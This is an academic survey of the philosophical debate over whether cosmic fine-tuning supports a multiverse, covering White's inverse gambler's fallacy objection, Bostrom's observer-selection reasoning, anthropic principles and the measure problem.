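White can therefore accept, as Goff reports, that if we already had reason to believe in a suitable multiverse, it would undermine the fine-tuning argument for design. John Earman took a similar view in 1987. He allowed that a multiverse could relieve people's puzzlement about features of our universe, but said they would first need "substantive reasons" for believing in it. Bostrom quotes Earman and disagrees, because he thinks the relief of puzzlement can itself be some reason to believe in a multiverse.

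### Whether our universe could have been different

White also assumes that our universe could have had other constants. Rodney Holder objected in 2002 that it could not. If our universe is by definition the one with these constants, it exists whenever some universe has them, and E and E′ are equivalent. More universes would then make E more likely. Neil Manson and Michael Thrush argued more cautiously in 2003 that Hacking and White had assumed, without argument, that our universe could have had other constants.

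Goff thinks the inflationary multiverse supplies the missing argument. A bubble starts as a region of inflating space whose physics is not yet settled. Many philosophers follow Saul Kripke in thinking that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg, and Goff suggests that a bubble likewise could not have come from a different region. Random processes gave our region life-permitting constants, but they could easily have given it others. The number of other regions going through the same process did not affect the odds for ours. Defenders of this multiverse therefore can't use Holder's reply.

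They could say that a bubble's constants alone make it the universe it is. But then two bubbles with the same constants would be the same universe even if they were in different places, which can't be right. They could instead say that the constants and the place are both essential. Goff points out that the original region could then not be identical to our universe, since the region could have had other constants and our universe could not. They would have to say that the region gave rise to a second object, when it is more natural to say that it *became* our universe, as an embryo becomes an adult.

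If a bubble's history is the right way to identify it, Goff's argument is a good answer to Holder. Goff acknowledges that it doesn't answer every reply to White, and it applies to only one kind of multiverse. Physicists are not much help with the metaphysics. When Manson surveyed cosmologists, most who took a side thought our universe could have had different constants, but many found phrases like "this very universe" obscure.

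### Evidence for a single universe

Boyce and Swenson argue in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse* that if Hacking and White are right, fine-tuning tends to favour a single universe. They start from White's result that, without design, E is equally likely however many universes there are. They then consider a possible designer who wants life to exist somewhere. Such a designer would have to put life in our universe if it were the only one, but could put life elsewhere and leave ours empty if there were many. So, given design, E is more likely if ours is the only universe.

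Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose design has a probability of 10% whether there is one universe or 25. Without design, the probability of E is 1/36. With design, it is 0.5 if there is one universe and 0.3 if there are 25. Then

$$P(E\mid 1)=0.1\times0.5+0.9\times\tfrac{1}{36}=0.075,$$

$$P(E\mid 25)=0.1\times0.3+0.9\times\tfrac{1}{36}=0.055.$$

If one universe and 25 were equally probable to begin with, learning E lowers the probability of 25 to about 42%.

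Michael Rota argues that a God who created many universes would have reason to make a good share of them habitable and no strong reason to create many lifeless ones. Boyce and Swenson reply that a designer might value variety, or might prefer elegant laws that let the constants vary. They add that most of our own universe is hostile to life, so if it was designed, the designer did not try to fill it with life. The argument needs only some chance that a designer would favour other universes over ours, but if that chance is small, the evidential effect is small too.

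The result also depends on treating design and the number of universes as independent beforehand. Boyce and Swenson assume this to isolate the direct effect, and don't claim that it is the correct starting point. Suppose a designer would be especially likely to make many universes, so that design has a probability of 20% if there are 25 universes and 10% if there is one. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of E given 25 universes rises to about 0.082, and learning E raises the probability of 25 universes to about 52%. Boyce and Swenson regard this as indirect support, because fine-tuning favours design and design in turn favours a multiverse. For someone who rules out design altogether, neither effect occurs, and E leaves the probability of a multiverse unchanged, as White said.

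## Bostrom's case that fine-tuning supports a multiverse, and later defences

White holds that E′ (some universe is life-permitting) would favour a multiverse if it were all we knew, but that E (our universe, α, is life-permitting) does not. Nick Bostrom argues in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* that these two views are incompatible.

Suppose you learn the facts in two steps, first that some universe is life-permitting and then that α is. On White's view, the first step raises the probability of a multiverse and the second brings it back to where it started:

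$$P(M\mid E')>P(M\mid E)=P(M).$$

If hearing that α is life-permitting lowers the probability at the second step, hearing the same about some other universe, β, must raise it. Bostrom sees no reason why it should matter which universe is life-permitting. We live in α, but we could do so only because it is life-permitting, so our living there is not a further coincidence to take into account.

White's setup, however, does supply a reason, because he assumes that α exists whether or not there are other universes, whereas β exists only if there are several. Learning that β permits life would therefore prove that there are other universes. In the earlier example, there is either one universe or 25, and any given universe has a 1 in 36 chance of permitting life. E′ makes 25 universes about 18.2 times as probable as one. If there is only one universe, the life-permitting one has to be α. If there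 are 25 and at least one permits life, the probability that α does is only about 0.055. Multiplying 18.2 by 0.055 gives about 1, so learning that α permits life makes the odds even again. The asymmetry follows from White's assumptions, so pointing it out doesn't refute him.

The dispute is then about whether we may hold the existence of our universe fixed. On Juhl and Oppy's alternative, our universe is more likely to exist if there are more universes, but this reasoning would favour a multiverse even without fine-tuning. Schell (2014), in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, calls this the promiscuity objection, and Bostrom agrees that a good argument must avoid it.

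Schell also gives a better reason not to hold α's existence fixed. Even if one universe would have existed regardless, we would need to know that it was ours to hold α's existence fixed. We would know this, and White's setup would fit our situation, if we had discovered that our universe was the first in a series of unknown length, but we have not.

### Physical and evidential independence

White's main premise is that the births of universes are like independent rolls of a die. Bostrom replies that events can be physically independent without being independent as evidence. Suppose there is one big universe and one small one, and you think three pairs are equally likely: big *a* with small *d*, big *b* with small *e*, and big *c* with small *e*. If you learn that the small universe is *e*, the probability that the big one is *b* or *c* rises from two thirds to 1, although neither universe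 affects the other.

This shows that White's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, though the conclusion could still be true. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, give an example closer to the dispute. There is either one universe, stamped "Universe One" on the outside, or also a second, stamped "Universe Two". Roger lives in Universe One but can't see the stamp, and he calls his universe α. The physical chance that Universe One would contain life was 1/*n*. But Roger doesn't know that α is Universe One, so he can't simply use that chance as his probability that α contains life.

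The way a name is defined can make this difference. Let β now name Universe One if Universe One contains life or is the only universe, and Universe Two otherwise. If each universe has a 1 in 36 chance of life, the probability that β contains life is 1/36 if there is one universe and about 1/18 if there are two. These probabilities hold even if β turns out to be Universe One. The name α is less clear-cut, because Roger introduced it for wherever he is, and it is unclear what it would refer to if he were nowhere.

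Bostrom's other two objections to the premise are weaker. He first argues that universes may not be physically independent, since the bubbles in eternal inflation share a background and a mechanism. But a shared cause only makes bubbles more alike, which doesn't mean that having more of them makes ours more likely to permit life. He also argues that E′ could not be evidence for other universes unless the outcome in one carried information about the others. That seems wrong, because more rolls of the dice make a double six somewhere more likely even if every roll is independent.

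### The angel and the messenger

Bostrom makes his positive case with a parable about how news of a universe might reach you. You are an angel, and God has gone away to create either one universe or many, which you think equally likely. A messenger returns and reports that α exists. Your conclusion should depend on what the messenger set out to do. As before, the numbers assume one universe or 25.

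If he simply visited some universe and it happened to be α, you have learned nothing about how many universes there are, so the probability of 25 stays at 0.5. It would stay there even if he added that α contained life, because a universe picked at random has the same 1 in 36 chance of life in either case. Hacking's gambler is in the same situation.

Suppose instead that he picked α at random from a long list of possible universes and checked whether it existed. Finding it would be 25 times as likely if God had made 25 universes rather than one, so the probability that God made 25 would rise to 25/26, or about 0.96. But we didn't pick our universe from a list and then discover that it existed.

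In the third case, the messenger looks for a universe with observers and reports the one he finds. This is closer to our position, since nobody observes a universe without observers. If God was determined to make at least one inhabited universe, the messenger was certain to find one, and the probability that there are 25 universes stays at 0.5. If God left it to chance, the messenger is much more likely to find one if there are 25 universes, and that probability rises to about 0.95, the same as for E′.

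The number of inhabited universes makes no further difference, because two effects cancel out. Suppose there are *k* possible inhabited universes, all equally likely to exist, and *N* of them do. The chance that α is among them is *N*/*k*, and if it is, the chance that the messenger reports α and not one of the others is 1/*N*. So

$$\frac{N}{k}\times\frac{1}{N}=\frac{1}{k},$$

whatever *N* is, as long as there is at least one. With a 1 in 36 chance of life, a thousand universes would almost certainly include an inhabited one. A million would do no better, so the report gives no reason to prefer a million to a thousand.

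Bostrom adds a fourth case to correct an omission in the parable. The messenger should pick an observer at random, so universes with more observers are more likely to be selected. This makes no difference if all inhabited universes have the same number of observers.

Bostrom's full answer has two parts. First, scientists prefer simple theories, so a theory with many constants that must be set by hand gives them a reason to look for a better one. This reason has little to do with life, since a theory with a single constant could be very simple and still finely tuned. Second, a multiverse theory can make it probable that we would observe a fine-tuned universe, even if such universes are very rare, because the others contain no observers. Fine-tuning therefore supports a multiverse to the extent that some multiverse theory is simpler than its rivals and makes at least one inhabited universe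 likely. That support would disappear if a simple theory of a single universe turned out to fit the data.

### Observers as evidence

The fourth case is an informal version of the self-sampling assumption, Bostrom's rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of the actual observers in your reference class. Your reference class consists of the observers you count as relevantly like yourself. The self-indication assumption is the rival rule that your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. Isaacs and colleagues compare both with a third rule, under which you treat "I observe this" as if it were only "someone observes this".

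The table gives the probability of 25 universes under each rule, starting from 0.5 and assuming equally many observers in each habitable universe. For the third rule, it also assumes that your evidence is very detailed.

| Rule | 1 in 36 universes habitable | Every universe habitable |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Self-indication | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| "Someone observes this" | about 0.96 | about 0.96 |

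All three rules support a multiverse, but the support comes from fine-tuning only with self-sampling. With self-indication, it comes from the existence of observers and would be just as strong if every universe were full of life. White made this objection in 2003. He added that tighter fine-tuning would weaken the self-indication argument, but Isaacs and colleagues show that this is a mistake, because tighter fine-tuning reduces the expected number of observers by the same factor whether there is one universe or 25.

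Few philosophers accept the third rule, under which the support comes mostly from irrelevant detail. If you open a book of random letters, the existence of 10¹⁰⁰ universes would make it far more likely that someone, somewhere, reads exactly that text. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that reading one such book would raise the probability of a multiverse of that size from one in a million to near certainty.

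If we did know that our universe was the first in a series, self-indication would give White's answer, 0.5. Self-sampling would lower the probability of 25 universes to about 0.42, because a random observer would be less likely to live in the first universe if others were inhabited too. Schell makes this point about White's model in general. So self-sampling supports a multiverse only if we don't treat our universe as one that was bound to exist.

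Both of the main rules have awkward consequences. Self-indication favours enormous worlds even before we have any astronomical evidence. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that a device will destroy humanity in 2200, and that otherwise we will spread through space for a billion years. A random human is much more likely to live this early if the device goes off, so self-sampling implies that you should be almost sure it will.

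### Two theorems

Since every known rule has problems, Isaacs and colleagues ask whether any reasonable rule could avoid supporting a multiverse. They make four assumptions:

- Each universe gets its features independently and with the same probabilities, however many universes there are.
- Nobody's evidence depends on what happens in other universes.
- If the inhabited universes in two possible worlds match, so that their inhabitants have the same evidence, your evidence can't favour one world over the other.
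- You are certain that there is at least one observer.

Let *p* be the probability that a single universe is inhabited. The first theorem is that your evidence favours *n* universes over one whenever *n* is greater than 1 and less than 1/*p*. If *p* is 1/36, *n* can be any whole number from 2 to 35.

The proof is short enough to run on the example of 25. Consider only the possibility that exactly one universe is inhabited. Its probability is 1/36, or 0.028, if there is one universe. If there are 25, it is

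$$25\times\frac{1}{36}\times\left(\frac{35}{36}\right)^{24}\approx 0.353,$$

which is 12.7 times as large. The extra lifeless universes make no difference to anyone's evidence, so your evidence can't change that ratio. If there is only one universe, you know it is inhabited, so there is nothing more to add on that side. If there are 25, several may be inhabited, which can only add to the total. From even odds, any rule that meets the four conditions must therefore give 25 universes a probability of at least 93%.

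The second theorem covers a multiverse of any finite size but also assumes that, if every universe were inhabited, your evidence would not favour a single universe over many. Isaacs and colleagues are less confident about this assumption. Under self-sampling, it fails if our universe has unusually few observers for an inhabited universe.

To keep his conclusion, White would most naturally reject the third assumption. Suppose two worlds each contain one inhabited universe, exactly alike, but the second also contains 24 lifeless ones. On White's view, your evidence favours the first world by 25 to 1, because in the second the inhabited universe would probably not have been α. That makes sense if you know that α would have existed in either world. But you could not learn this from anything you observe inside your universe, so the theorem is a more serious challenge to White than the symmetry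 argument.

The theorem doesn't show that the support for a multiverse comes from fine-tuning itself, since self-indication also satisfies the conditions. The first assumption is also an idealisation. It fails if a designer cares only that there is life somewhere, a possibility Boyce and Swenson used to argue for a single universe.

### How we came to observe this universe

In *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, Bradley (2009) traces the gambler's mistake to how he came to see the roll. An urn contains one ball or two, depending on a coin toss, and further tosses decide whether each ball is big or small. If you draw a ball at random and it is small, you learn nothing about the number of balls. But if the urn has a hole that only small balls fit through, a small ball comes out with probability 1/2 if there is one ball and 3/4 if there are two. Seeing a small ball come out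 therefore raises the probability that there are two balls from 50% to 60%. Bradley thinks we are in the second situation, because only life-permitting universes can be observed.

Klaas Landsman answered in 2016 with a different analogy, in which there may be one urn or many, each containing a single ball, and you can watch only one particular urn. Seeing a small ball come out of that urn isn't evidence for or against the existence of others, however small the hole. The two analogies differ over whether we should reason as if we could have found ourselves in another universe.

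Bradley thinks we should, because whatever it takes for you to exist, perhaps a certain planet, history and set of parents, could in principle have come about elsewhere. He also argues that a multiverse gains support even if you could have existed only in α. In his example, a million people are each paired with one possible roll of the dice. If there is only one roll, only the person paired with it goes to the laboratory, and if there are a million, everyone goes. Each person who goes then falls asleep and wakes only if their own roll is a double six. If you wake up, you have evidence of many rolls. But as Bradley says, the evidence is that you went to the laboratory at all, not that you got a double six. This second argument therefore supports a multiverse without making fine-tuning relevant.

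Schell finds a similar problem in the first one. Your existence requires much more than a life-permitting universe. If it is improbable even in such a universe, more universes make it more likely, whether or not the constants are finely tuned. Schell's solution is self-sampling, on which the relevant question is whether any observers exist, not whether *you* do.

Epstein (2016), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, rejects a different part of White's argument. He would replace the requirement of total evidence with a "Predesignation Requirement", under which someone assessing the outcome of a chance process may use only evidence they could have described before seeing it. "Some universe permits life" seems to meet this requirement, whereas we could name α only once we were in it. On this view, we should reason from E′, which supports a multiverse. Paul Draper,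 one of White's defenders, replies in *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) that Epstein's two counterexamples to the requirement of total evidence fail on at least one natural reading of it. Bostrom accepts that requirement, so his case doesn't depend on who is right.

### Planets, ancestors and an undecided question

Earth's size, chemistry and distance from the Sun also look finely tuned for life, but hardly anyone finds this mysterious, because there are so many other planets. In *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, Friederich (2018) asks what we should have concluded if we had known of no planet but our own. We might have inferred that there were others, but someone could have coherently objected that other planets would not make *this* one more likely to be habitable and that we were just lucky.

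The same goes for our ancestors over the last 500 million years, all of whom survived long enough to reproduce. We can say we picked them out by their success, or that we were lucky. Nobody argues about which description is right, because we already know they had many less fortunate relatives. Friederich concludes that these cases don't settle the argument about universes, and that by established standards of rationality the question may have no determinate answer.

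That may be right about the analogies, but it is less convincing about the whole question, because the theorems of Isaacs and colleagues at least show which assumptions someone must give up to say we were just lucky.

In *A New Fine-Tuning Argument for the Multiverse* (2019), Friederich tries to avoid the problem by treating the fact that our universe permits life as background knowledge rather than as evidence. He points out that standard anthropic reasoning already works this way, and argues that Hacking's charge then does not apply.

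### Testing a multiverse by what is typical

Direct evidence of other universes would make much of this debate unnecessary. Friederich mentions that a collision between our bubble universe and another might have left traces. A multiverse theory could also predict that some constant has nearly the same value in every universe, which we could check in ours. But many multiverse theories allow the constants to vary widely, and physicists then usually ask whether our observations are typical of those that observers would make.

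Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, explain why some test like this is hard to avoid. For example, two theories of a vast universe might disagree about the value of a constant. The first implies that about 1 in 20 of those who measure it get 34.31, and the second implies that about 1 in 1,000 do. If you get 34.31, that seems to favour the first theory by about 50 to 1. But the universe is so large that *someone* almost certainly gets 34.31 on either theory. If our evidence were only that someone got this result, we could not use experiments to tell such theories apart.

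Sorini and colleagues estimate that half of all observers in such a multiverse would measure a cosmological constant more than 539 times ours, which can serve as a test of this kind. Our value is on the low side by this estimate, but the test's reliability depends on their assumptions about where observers arise and which values are likely.

It also matters which observers you count. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that it would be foolish to reject a theory on which many oddly shaped aliens exist just because you see a human in the mirror. But some theories do seem to deserve rejection because they make us atypical. If a fixed stock of particles moves around forever, chance will eventually produce every possible arrangement. Most observers would be "Boltzmann brains", which form by accident in otherwise disordered surroundings and soon fall apart. Nothing we see is logically inconsistent with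 this, but almost none of those observers would see an orderly world like ours.

In an infinite universe, it isn't clear what "most" means. Suppose there are infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains. You could list them with two ordinary observers for every brain, or with two brains for every ordinary observer, and either list would eventually include everyone. Choosing between such ways of counting is what cosmologists call the measure problem. It arises in eternal inflation because that process usually produces infinitely many bubbles. You can get an answer by counting up to a certain time and then letting that time increase, but in relativity there is no unique way to divide spacetime into moments.

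Bostrom's basic comparison partly escapes the problem, because one can ask, without counting observers, how likely it is that at least one inhabited universe exists. But choosing between two infinite multiverses by what their typical observers see does require a measure. The problem is worse for the self-indication assumption, which would favour any theory with infinitely many observers over every theory with finitely many, whatever the evidence.
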